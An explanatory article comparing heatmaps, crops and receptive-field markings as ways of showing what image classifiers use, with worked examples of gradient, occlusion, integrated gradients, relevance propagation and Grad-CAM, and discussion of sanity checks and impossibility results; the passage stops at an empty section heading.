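# Heatmaps, cropped regions and receptive fields: three ways to show what a neural network uses in an image

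## What are the three kinds of picture, and what question does each answer?

A neural network for image recognition takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "saxophone". The label does not show whether the network used the instrument, the player's hands or the stage behind them. Researchers often present their explanations on the photograph itself, and three forms are common. A heatmap colours the image according to how much each pixel contributed to a result. A crop shows only a region that a person or a procedure has selected as important, either by cutting it out or by hiding the rest. A receptive-field marking outlines the area of the image that one element inside the network can respond to. The three look much alike in print because each highlights part of a photograph, but they come from different calculations and support different conclusions.

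### Image classifiers, units and feature maps

An image classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, one for each class it can recognise. Research on explaining vision models mainly concerns classifiers, according to *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023), which describes this list as a prediction vector. Each number is the class score for its class. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), the score represents the certainty that a type of object is present in the image. A class score can be either a raw score, which can be any number, or a probability, which some networks produce by converting the raw scores into values that add up to 1.

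Computers store an image as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for a greyscale picture and usually three values per pixel for a colour one. A convolutional neural network, the type for which researchers first developed many of these explanation methods, processes the grid with filters, which are small grids of weights. In a convolution, the network slides a filter across the image and, at every position, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. A filter with positive weights on its left side and equal negative weights on its right gives a large result where a bright area lies to the left of a dark one, and a result near zero on an evenly lit wall.

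A feature map is the grid of results from one filter. A layer of a modern network often has dozens or hundreds of filters, each producing its own feature map. A unit, which many papers call a "neuron", is the computing element at one position in a feature map. All the units in a feature map use the same weights and differ only in the part of the image they cover.

The next layer runs its own filters over the feature maps of the layer below. Each unit's value depends on a sum of contributions from units in the layer below, each of which depends on several pixels. A unit deep in the network therefore depends on a larger area of the image than a unit in the first layer. Most networks also apply a simple nonlinear function between layers, very often one that replaces negative values with 0. The last layers combine the units into class scores.

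### What each picture contains

A heatmap shows an attribution map in colour, usually laid over the photograph. The attribution map assigns each pixel or region a number for its contribution to a chosen output for one image. The heatmap answers the question "how much did each pixel count?" and shows the full set of graded values, including the low ones. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists seven names for these methods and their results, among them sensitivity map, saliency map, pixel attribution map and feature relevance.

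A crop contains less information than a heatmap because each pixel is either in it or not. The shape is normally a rectangle, though some methods follow the outline of an object or pick out scattered patches. A crop answers the question "which region does this method identify as important?", and the answer depends on the method's criterion for importance. One strict criterion is sufficiency. A region is sufficient if the network keeps its decision, or a stated share of its confidence, when all other pixels are hidden. A crop need not meet any criterion, since a person can also draw a box by eye.

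Two pictures of a handwritten "3" in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* show the difference between marking an object and grading its parts. One highlights the whole digit, as a tool for separating objects from their background would, without showing which strokes mattered. The other shows the parts of the image that the classifier used. The paper calls both pictures heatmaps, although the first gives the same kind of information as a crop. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025) makes the opposite slip. It defines a saliency mask as a highlighted subset of the input, such as a set of pixels, that is mainly responsible for an outcome, but its examples include Grad-CAM, a widely used method that normally produces a graded map. People who test explanations on users have reason to distinguish these forms, and *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based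 Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) compares bounding boxes and heatmaps as separate kinds of explanation.

A receptive field belongs to a unit and answers the question "what could this unit respond to?" *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) defines it as the portion of the input that can contribute to a neuron's activation, and adds that the neuron's connections to lower layers determine it. It can be worked out from the network's architecture, without any image. It sets an upper limit on the size of the pattern a unit can detect. For example, a unit whose receptive field is 20 pixels wide cannot respond to the whole of a face 200 pixels wide, whatever its weights are. This is the theoretical receptive field. Researchers also measure narrower versions that depend on sample images.

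### Seven pixels, drawn three ways

A network small enough to work through by hand makes the comparison exact. Its input is a single row of seven pixels, x1 to x7. It has two layers, each with one filter of weights (1, 2, 1), and no nonlinear function. A first-layer unit adds its left neighbour, twice the pixel at its own position and its right neighbour, so the units centred on pixels 3, 4 and 5 compute

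h3 = x2 + 2·x3 + x4

h4 = x3 + 2·x4 + x5

h5 = x4 + 2·x5 + x6

The second-layer unit centred on pixel 4 applies the same weights to these three values. It computes h3 + 2·h4 + h5, which works out as

x2 + 4·x3 + 6·x4 + 4·x5 + x6

Pixel 4 has the largest weight because it reaches the unit by three routes: through h3 with weight 1, h4 with weight 2 × 2 = 4, and h5 with weight 1. Pixels 1 and 7 have no route to the unit.

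Let the input be A = (5, 3, 0, 1, 2, 0, 4). The first-layer values are h3 = 4, h4 = 4 and h5 = 5, and the unit's value is 4 + 8 + 5 = 17. The table shows the numbers that the three pictures of this unit depend on, with one picture per row below them.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in input A | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Weight in the unit | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
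| Heatmap (contribution) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Crop (keeps at least 80%) | hidden | hidden | hidden | shown | shown | hidden | hidden |
| Receptive field | outside | inside | inside | inside | inside | inside | outside |

In the heatmap, each pixel's contribution is its value times its weight, and the contributions add up to 17. Pixel 5 gets the strongest colour even though pixel 4 has a larger weight, because pixel 5 is twice as bright. Pixel 1 gets no colour even though it is the brightest.

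We can define the crop as the smallest set of pixels that keeps at least 80% of the total, or 13.6, when every other pixel is set to 0. Pixel 5 alone gives 8, while pixels 4 and 5 together give 14, or about 82%. No other pair gives more than 11, so the crop shows pixels 4 and 5 as one block, without their separate contributions of 6 and 8. With a 90% threshold, the crop would also have to include pixel 2.

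The receptive field is pixels 2 to 6. It includes pixels 3 and 6, which contributed nothing to this result, because they would have contributed with other values. It also stays the same for every input. If all seven pixels are black, with value 0, then the unit's value is 0, the heatmap is blank and a crop has no total to preserve, but the receptive field is still pixels 2 to 6.

### Display, calculation and target

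Anyone who makes such a figure decides what to draw, how to calculate it, and which number in the network to explain. These decisions are easy to mistake for a single one because the name of a familiar method tends to specify several of them.

Quite different calculations can produce a heatmap. Multiplying values by weights gave the heatmap row above. Another method is leave-one-out, which The Gradient's *A Visual History of Interpretation for Image Recognition* introduces as the one a newcomer might invent first. It divides the image into small regions, sets one region at a time to zero, and scores each region by how far the prediction moves. In the seven-pixel network, setting pixel 5 to zero lowers the unit from 17 to 9, a drop of 8. Doing the same for the other pixels reproduces the whole row. The two calculations agree because this network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, and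 because 0 stands for a missing pixel. In a real network, which has nonlinear steps, they usually give different heatmaps.

*Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations* (Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai, 2020) lists four ways of finding the important pixels: partial derivatives, Taylor decomposition (which approximates the network's function by its first-order terms), passing relevance backward from layer to layer, and covering parts of the image. It argues that, as visualisations, all four belong in one category because they all use the heatmap. An end user can see how well the coloured pixels separate a horse from its background but cannot tell how a method arrived at them. This is a good reason to name the calculation whenever one shows a heatmap, but a weaker reason to treat the methods as equivalent, because two maps that look equally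 neat can still differ in faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes.

One calculation can also end in different kinds of picture. Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024), in *REVEX*, set out a framework for methods that explain a prediction by removing parts of the input. They built it for video, by extending an earlier scheme with three choices, and it has seven steps:

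1. Divide the input into regions.
2. Choose which regions to remove together.
3. Choose how many altered copies to test.
4. Replace the removed regions with something, such as black or a blur.
5. Choose which aspect of the model's behaviour to record.
6. Summarise the results as a relevance score for each region.
7. Display the scores.

The choice between a heatmap and a crop can be made at the last step, when the result is displayed. Gaya-Morey and colleagues list heatmaps as one option for display. Another is to show only some regions: a fixed number of the most relevant ones, all those above a minimum score, or the most relevant ones in order until their total relevance reaches a threshold. Applied to the contributions (0, 3, 0, 6, 8, 0, 0), the last rule selects pixel 5, then pixel 4, and stops at a total of 14, which gives exactly the crop in the table. The match is again partly due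 to the simple example, in which the value of a set is the sum of its members' contributions. In their own experiment, Gaya-Morey and colleagues adapted six removal methods to video and showed the results of all six as heatmaps.

All three pictures also depend on the target, even when the network and the image stay the same. The table explains an internal unit. Suppose we instead turn the toy network into a classifier with a single class, whose score is the sum of the three second-layer units centred on pixels 3, 4 and 5. For input A, those units have values 23, 17 and 20, so the class score is 60, and the pixels' contributions to it are (5, 15, 0, 14, 22, 0, 4). The smallest set that keeps 80% of the score is now pixels 2, 4 and 5, which contribute 51 and do not form a single block. The receptive field of the class score is the whole row. In most real classifiers, too, every pixel is connected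 to the class score, which is why people mark receptive fields for internal units and seldom for the final output.

A heatmap can explain either a class score or the value of a unit inside the network. Most explain a class score. Referring to these, *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) objects that heatmaps are local, meaning that each concerns one input, and that they give no insight into the network's internal encodings. The first objection holds for any attribution map, but the second needs a qualification, since the same calculations can start from a unit and show which pixels raised its value in a given image. Even then, a single map doesn't show what the unit does with other images.

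Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) draw similar distinctions in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which merges the categories of more than 50 earlier surveys. They separate the object of an explanation from the type of information the explanation gives. The object may be the processing that leads to an output, or an inner representation such as a unit or a layer. They also separate the type of information from its presentation, and note that the two are mostly independent.

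### How surveys sort the methods

Published surveys classify these methods differently, so the same method may appear under several headings. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) sorts them by mechanism and purpose. Input modification methods treat the network as a black box, change the image and measure the effect. The standard example moves a grey square across the image step by step and records the change in activation at each position. Deconvolutional methods use the network's internal layers, starting from an activation of interest and working backwards to find each pixel's contribution. Input reconstruction methods search for or generate an image that strongly activates a unit, or that produces the same activations as a given image.

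Input modification and deconvolution belong together when methods are grouped by the kind of picture they produce, because both typically yield a heatmap. Input reconstruction fits none of the three groups, because it produces a new image instead of marking the original. The grouping also doesn't depend on which part of the network is being explained. Grün and colleagues allow for effects on the output or on intermediate layers, so moving a grey square across the image can help explain a class score or a single unit.

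*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes each method along four dimensions: intent (whether the method explains a finished model or builds interpretability into it), object (whether it explains one sample, a category or the whole model), presentation (what the explanation looks like) and methodology. Under presentation, the survey places heatmaps and segmentation masks in a group called "attention", for spatial masks that highlight parts of the input. It places image patches in a different group, "exemplar", with prototypes and generated images.

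Crops therefore fall into both categories. A segmentation mask with a clear boundary counts as attention, while a rectangular patch counts as an example of the evidence behind a prediction. This split makes sense for methods that compare part of a new image with stored patches from training images, as some bird classifiers do with beaks, but less sense for a box drawn around the important part of one photograph, which serves the same purpose as a mask. Wan and colleagues allow for such cases, since their dimensions work as tags and one method can have several. Their forms of presentation don't include receptive fields.

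Other surveys leave out receptive fields as well. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) divides explanations for images into saliency maps, concept attribution, prototypes and counterfactuals. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review of 312 papers that introduced an explanation method, comes closest to distinguishing heatmaps from crops. It lists heatmaps, which have graded values, separately from localization, which marks a patch, segment or box as either important or not.

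The omission of receptive fields is understandable, because most surveys collect explanations of decisions, and the architecture determines a receptive field before the network makes a decision. Nauta and colleagues define an explanation more broadly, as a presentation, in terms people can understand, of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour. By functioning they mean its internal workings and data structures, so marking the pixels that can reach a unit can also count as an explanation.

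## How does a heatmap assign importance to pixels, and what does it leave out?

Five rules for calculating a heatmap recur in the literature: the gradient, occlusion, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM. Each measures a different quantity, although people read the colours as "importance" in all five. A pixel that scores high under one rule can therefore score zero under another.

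### The gradient

The gradient gives the rate at which the class score changes when one pixel changes by a tiny amount. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with the simplest classifier, which multiplies every pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the products. There, the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but close to one particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

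S(I) ≈ w · I + b, with w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Here S is the class score, b is a constant, and w contains one derivative for each pixel value. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, finds all the derivatives in a single backward pass. A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues used the largest of their absolute values as the pixel's value in the heatmap.

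For the seven-pixel network of the previous section, the gradient is the row of weights (0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0), whatever the input. Pixel 3 therefore gets as strong a colour as pixel 5, although pixel 3 was black in input A and contributed nothing. The gradient correctly measures the effect of a change, since brightening pixel 3 by 1 would raise the unit's value by 4. Multiplying each derivative by the pixel's value gives a map called gradient × input. For this network and input A, the map equals the contributions (0, 3, 0, 6, 8, 0, 0).

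Gradient maps of real networks look noisy, and *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera et al., 2021) describes several remedies. SmoothGrad adds random noise to copies of the image and averages their maps. Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass by discarding negative signals at every ReLU, the nonlinear step that replaces negative values with 0. The resulting map is much cleaner, but it no longer shows the gradient of the network's score.

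### Occlusion

Occlusion, the moving grey square of the previous section, measures a real change in the output instead of a rate. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, recorded the probability of the correct class at each position of the square. The importance of a position p is the loss that the square causes there:

importance(p) = S(x) − S(x with the square at p)

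In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face with a square sharply reduced the probability of "pomeranian", and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map of the last convolutional layer responded to the text on the car, while the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. Heatmaps for that feature map and for the class score would therefore highlight different parts of the car.

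The method is slow. Moving the square in steps of 8 pixels across a 224 × 224 pixel image takes up to 28 × 28, or 784, runs of the network, while computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. The experimenter also has to choose the size of the square. A small square may leave so much of an object visible that the score barely changes, and a large one blurs the map.

### Integrated gradients

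The gradient can miss a pixel that plainly matters. Take a network with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a simple function to show that the gradient violates a condition called sensitivity. Sensitivity requires that if an image and a baseline differ in one feature and the network gives them different predictions, that feature gets a nonzero score. The function's output equals its input up to x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. Changing the input from 2 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the input should get a nonzero score. But the curve is flat at x = 2, so the gradient is 0, and gradient × input is 0 × 2 = 0.

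Their method, integrated gradients, collects gradients along the whole way from the baseline x′ to the image x:

IG for pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For a photograph and a black baseline, α works like a dimmer switch, with the picture black at α = 0 and fully lit at α = 1. For f at x = 2 with baseline 0, the calculation goes as follows:

1. At stage α the input is 2α.
2. The gradient is 1 while 2α is below 1, which means for α below 1/2, and 0 after that.
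3. The integral of the gradient from α = 0 to α = 1 is therefore 1/2.
4. Multiplying by the distance from the baseline, 2 − 0, gives 1.

So the gradient at x = 2 is 0 and the integrated gradient is 1. The result also equals f(2) − f(0), as it must, because integrated gradients have a property called completeness:

sum of IG over all pixels = S(x) − S(x′)

Completeness means that the pixel values are in the same units as the class score. If the score rises from 0 to 0.9 between the black image and the photograph, the method divides exactly 0.9 among the pixels. In practice, a computer approximates the integral by averaging over a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, and they advise developers to check the sum. In the earlier example, five equal steps give 0.8 and 25 steps give 0.96.

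Any smooth path from the baseline to the image would satisfy completeness, so completeness alone does not single out this method. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by proving that it is the only single path that always gives equal numbers to two inputs that have equal values and play interchangeable roles in the network.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divide up the class score in another way. They start with the score at the output, call it relevance, and hand it back layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The total must stay the same in every layer. Each unit k passes its relevance Rₖ to the units below it in proportion to what each of them put in:

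Rᵢ = Σₖ (aᵢ wᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕ wₕₖ) × Rₖ

Here aᵢ is the value of unit i, wᵢₖ is the weight on its connection to unit k, and the lower sum runs over all the units h that feed into k.

In the seven-pixel network with input A, the unit's value of 17 is the sum of 4 from h3, 8 from h4 and 5 from h5, and these amounts are the relevance of the three first-layer units. Pixel 2 contributed 3 to h3 and pixel 4 contributed 1, so they get 3 and 1 of its relevance. Pixels 4 and 5 each contributed 2 to h4, so each gets half of its 8. Pixel 4 contributed 1 to h5 and pixel 5 contributed 4, so they get 1 and 4. The totals are 3 for pixel 2, 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 for pixel 4 and 4 + 4 = 8 for pixel 5, the same row as before.

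In larger networks, positive and negative inputs can nearly cancel, which leaves the fraction with a denominator close to 0. One remedy is to add a small quantity ε to the denominator, but this absorbs some relevance and so breaks exact conservation. Another is to distribute relevance separately over positive and negative inputs, with weights α and β that sum to 1. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) reviews these and other variants and says their main drawback is that users must tune the parameters, or mix the rules, for each data set. Bach and colleagues defined the method as a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy with different results, so a figure caption that mentions only "relevance propagation" is incomplete.

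The method also depends on how someone has built the network. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that compute the same function:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both networks return 1. In f, the two inputs reach the outer unit as 3 and −1, and the proportional rule, with the constant left out of the division, gives them relevance 1.5 and −0.5. In g, they reach it as 2 and −1, and the rule gives them relevance 2 and −1. Integrated gradients with baseline (0, 0) give 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. The difference between the two relevance propagation results is a defect if the heatmap should explain the function, but less of one if it should follow the computation inside a particular network.

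Relevance has become easier to compute in practice. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) sends relevance along the graph of elementary operations that software such as PyTorch already records to compute gradients, so the procedure is not tied to one type of architecture.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM does not follow the score all the way to the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop at the last convolutional layer, on the reasoning that its units respond to object parts and still have a position in the image. The procedure has six steps:

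1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps Aᵏ of that layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the raw class score with respect to every value in these maps.
3. Average the gradient over all Z positions of each map. The result is the map's channel weight, αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
4. Multiply each feature map by its channel weight and add the maps together.
5. Replace negative values with 0, which gives L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ).
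6. Enlarge the result to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in values between neighbouring cells.

Suppose the layer has two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells. The first has the value 4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere, with a channel weight of 0.5. The second has the value 2 in both bottom cells and 0 in the top cells, with a weight of −0.25. The weighted sum is 2 at the top left, 0 at the top right and −0.5 in both bottom cells. Step 5 removes the negative values, so the heatmap colours only the top left and doesn't show the evidence against the class in the lower half of the image.

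In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the map has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. Upsampling the map produces the heatmap's smooth contours, and relies on the assumption that each cell describes the part of the image directly beneath it.

Grad-CAM separates classes well. For a photograph with a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covered only the cat, while Guided Backpropagation gave nearly the same picture for both animals. Grad-CAM's maps also resembled occlusion maps of the same photograph but took a small fraction of the computation.

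### One word for several quantities

The table sets out what a high value means under each rule.

| Method | What the number measures | What the numbers add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in the score per tiny change in the pixel | Nothing in general |
| Occlusion | Loss of score when a patch hides the place | Nothing in general |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the change in score between baseline and image | Score of the image minus score of the baseline |
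| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Share of the score that arrives after proportional division in every layer | The score, if the chosen rule conserves it |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted activity at a place in a late layer, without negative values | Nothing in general |

The rules can disagree even on a function as simple as the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂). At the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because only the smaller value limits the result. Occlusion gives 1 to each input, since setting either to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a third answer, 1/2 each, which comes from averaging each input's effect over the possible orders of changing the inputs from their baseline to their actual values. They say that preferring one result over another is somewhat subjective.

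In other cases, methods with different names compute nearly the same thing. Nielsen and colleagues note that for convolutional networks with ReLUs, relevance propagation with the ε rule is a slightly modified gradient × input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace both the agreements and the conflicts to five choices: what the absence of a feature means, which reference the method compares with, which path it follows, which altered images it tries, and which quantity it conserves. They argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions. They also report a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order of features and 0 no relation.

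### Baseline, sign and scale

Changing the baseline can turn a strong colour into none. In the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the integrated gradient is 1 with a baseline of 0, but 0 with a baseline of 1, because f(1) and f(2) are equal. Both results satisfy completeness, since each equals the change in output from its own baseline to x = 2.

For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a class score near 0 and no visible content, and they use a black image. They note that an image of pure noise would also contain no object, but black may give cleaner edges. The formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline, a perfectly black pixel gets an importance of 0, even if it belongs to a black cat that the network has recognised. Occlusion has the same problem, because covering part of a grey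 wall with a grey square barely changes the image.

The sign of a pixel's value also matters. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of the lesions received positive values and the interiors negative ones, which suggests that the network relied on the boundary. A display of absolute values would have shown each lesion as one solid spot. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* follows a common convention for signed maps, in which red marks evidence for a class and blue marks evidence against it, on a scale from −1 to 1.

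To fit such a scale, software usually divides a map by its own largest absolute value, which removes the unit of measurement that completeness supplied. Halving the brightness of every pixel in input A reduces the network unit's value from 17 to 8.5, with contributions (0, 1.5, 0, 3, 4, 0, 0), but after division by the maximum, the heatmap is identical to the original. A weak response can therefore produce as vivid a red spot as a strong one.

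The same colour can mean different things in different heatmaps. In one figure of *Grad-CAM*, red marks a high value for the class in the Grad-CAM panels, but blue marks the evidence for the class in the occlusion panels beside them. The caption explains the difference, but a reader who looks only at the pictures would think the two methods contradict each other.

### What the colours omit

A heatmap shows where something mattered, but not which property of that place the network used. If the flank of a tabby cat is red, the network could have relied on the stripes, the colour of the fur or the outline of the body. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that their coarse map leaves it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat", and they multiply it by Guided Backpropagation to bring out details such as stripes and pointed ears. A sharper map narrows down the location but still doesn't show which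 property mattered, because the pixels of a stripe have a colour, a width and an edge. The gradient contains some information about colour because it has separate derivatives for red, green and blue, but the usual display keeps only the largest. Testing one property at a time requires altered images, such as a cat with grey fur and the same stripes.

A heatmap also can't show how pixels act in combination, because it holds one number per pixel and none for pairs of pixels. For example, suppose one network averages two inputs and another multiplies them. At the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), both return 1, and integrated gradients assign 0.5 to each input in both networks. If one input drops to 0, the average falls to 0.5 but the product falls to 0. The two heatmaps are therefore identical even though the first network adds up evidence and the second needs both inputs. Sundararajan and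 colleagues state that their method does not address interactions between features or the logic a network uses.

Finally, a heatmap seldom shows what would change the decision. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* includes a relevance map that shows which areas count for and against classifying a handwritten "3" as a "9". A blue area at the upper left marks the missing stroke that would close the loop. A reader who knows digits can guess that drawing the stroke would help turn the 3 into a 9, but the map itself contains only negative numbers there. Occlusion can show a little more if the experimenter records the predicted labels along with the scores. Zeiler and Fergus did so, which let them report that the label changed from Pomeranian to tennis ball.

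### Removing pixels in order of relevance

To compare heatmaps for faithfulness, researchers need a test that does not rely on visual judgement. Comparing the map with the outline of the object is unsound, because a network may use the background. Sundararajan and colleagues show a heatmap for an image of a butterfly that also highlights the leaf the butterfly sits on. A test based on object outlines would score this map lower, even though the network may have used the leaf.

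Wojciech Samek and colleagues proposed a test that uses only the network's output, in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. It ranks the regions of an image by their value in the heatmap, destroys them one after another with the most relevant first, and records how fast the class score falls. The result is the average drop over all steps:

average drop = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [S(x) − S(x after k removals)]

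Here L is the number of removals, and the measure also averages over all test images. In the seven-pixel network, if we rank pixels by contribution, we remove pixels 5, 4 and then 2, and the unit's value falls from 17 to 9, 3 and 0. The average drop is (0 + 8 + 14 + 17)/4, or 9.75. If we rank by gradient, we remove pixel 4 first, and pixels 3 and 5 tie for second. If we remove pixel 3 before pixel 5, the value goes from 17 to 11, 11 and 3, and the average drop is 6.5.

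Samek and colleagues divided images into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and replaced the 100 squares ranked highest in each heatmap, 15.7% of the image, with random values. They repeated this ten times to reduce the influence of chance. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections and two classifiers that other groups had trained. Relevance propagation produced the largest drop in the classifier's score on all three collections. Deconvolution, a backward method close to Guided Backpropagation, came second, and the gradient came last. On SUN397, the gradient did worse than a random order of squares. The researchers suggest that the classifier's local slopes were unreliable on these images because it had learned from a different collection. The relevance maps also compressed better, to an average of 154 kilobytes on SUN397 against 183 for the gradient, which the researchers take as a sign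 of less noise.

These results support relevance propagation as a way of ranking regions for removal, with some reservations. All five researchers had helped to invent the method, although they did not tune its settings for the test. Samek and colleagues acknowledge that the test is poorly suited to the gradient, which measures the effect of tiny changes, because the test destroys whole squares. The test also uses only the order of the regions, so two heatmaps with the same order but very different values would get the same score.

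Sundararajan and colleagues raise the deeper objection that an image with squares of random noise looks like nothing in the training data. The score may fall for that reason alone, whether or not the squares held the evidence. They could not think of an empirical test that separates the effect of strange images from a fault in the network or the heatmap, so they turned to formal conditions such as completeness.

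### Randomising the network

If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the heatmap. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, working from the output layer down until all the weights were random, and compared the heatmap with the original at each stage. Second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

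The maps from Guided Backpropagation and from its combination with Grad-CAM hardly changed when the weights were randomized, on any of the networks or data sets. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without any training. The maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM did change, and the researchers count both methods as passing the test. Grad-CAM's result depends partly on the measure, however, because by structural similarity, a score for how alike two pictures look, its maps on the ImageNet network stayed as close to the originals as those of Guided Backpropagation.

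In maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input, a bird remained recognisable after several blocks of weights were randomised, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. But with the signs included, the correlation fell to about 0 almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The bird stayed recognisable because both methods multiply by the pixel values. In input A, pixels 3 and 6 are black, so gradient × input gives them 0 whatever the weights are, and the shape of the dark areas remains after every randomisation. A reader who sees only absolute values could mistake the outline of the input for an explanation of the network.

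Later reruns of the randomisation test broadly agree with the original results. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), relevance propagation still showed the structure of a bird after several blocks of the network were randomised, and a modified rule removed much of that structure. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified on the backward pass produced different maps when the weights were randomised.

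*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of these checks depends on the images. When a picture contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both yield a map of that object because there is nothing else in the picture. The paper therefore uses pictures with several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted that object and produced maps clearly different from those of a random network, so both passed.

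This criticism weakens the checks as a way of ranking methods, and it shows that Guided Backpropagation can carry information about what a network has learned. But for ordinary photographs, the Guided Backpropagation maps of trained and random networks still look alike, so someone who has only the map cannot tell which kind of network produced it. Passing the checks is also weak evidence that a map explains a decision correctly, since the map can change with the network's weights and still mislead about the reasons for the decision.

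### What no complete and linear method can guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a user can infer from an attribution how the network would behave if a feature changed. Their result covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Linearity requires that, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, the number assigned to a feature depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values from game theory.

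A small example conveys the idea. Consider three functions at x = 2 with baseline 0:

- f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is flat at x = 2
- g(x) = x/2, which rises there
- h(x) = 2x − 3·ReLU(x − 1), which falls there

All three functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 2, so by completeness the attribution is 1 for each of them. Their gradients at x = 2 are 0, 1/2 and −1, which means a slightly higher input would leave the first output unchanged, raise the second and lower the third. The attribution doesn't distinguish between these cases.

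Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this into a hypothesis-testing problem. The user sees an attribution and must choose between two hypotheses about the model, for example that its output increases with a feature or that it decreases. A good decision rule has high specificity (it seldom rejects the first hypothesis when that hypothesis is true) and high sensitivity (it usually rejects the first when the second is true). Someone who ignores the attribution and rejects the first hypothesis with probability p has a specificity of 1 − p and a sensitivity of p, which always sum to 1. By the theorem, a user of complete and linear methods cannot count on doing better than such guessing across all the models in question.

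The theorem assumes that the baseline is some distance from the image, as a black picture normally is, and that the class of models includes functions with many bends, as the class of moderately sized ReLU networks does. It does not apply to linear models, for which attributions give the right answer. It concerns guarantees over a whole class of models, so an individual heatmap may still be right. In experiments on eight standard data sets of tables and images, Bilodeau and colleagues found evidence that the problem also occurs outside the worst case. They recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which can outperform elaborate attribution methods. If a watermark on an X-ray is suspected of influencing the model, this means changing the watermark and checking how the predicted probability of disease responds.

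*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes another limit, which applies when features carry nearly the same information. It holds that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. A computer has verified the proof, which assumes only that equally good models can rank the features differently. Neighbouring pixels share much of their information, but the paper's examples are decision trees and linear models, so the size of the effect in image networks is still an open question.

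### Vision transformers and the state of evaluation

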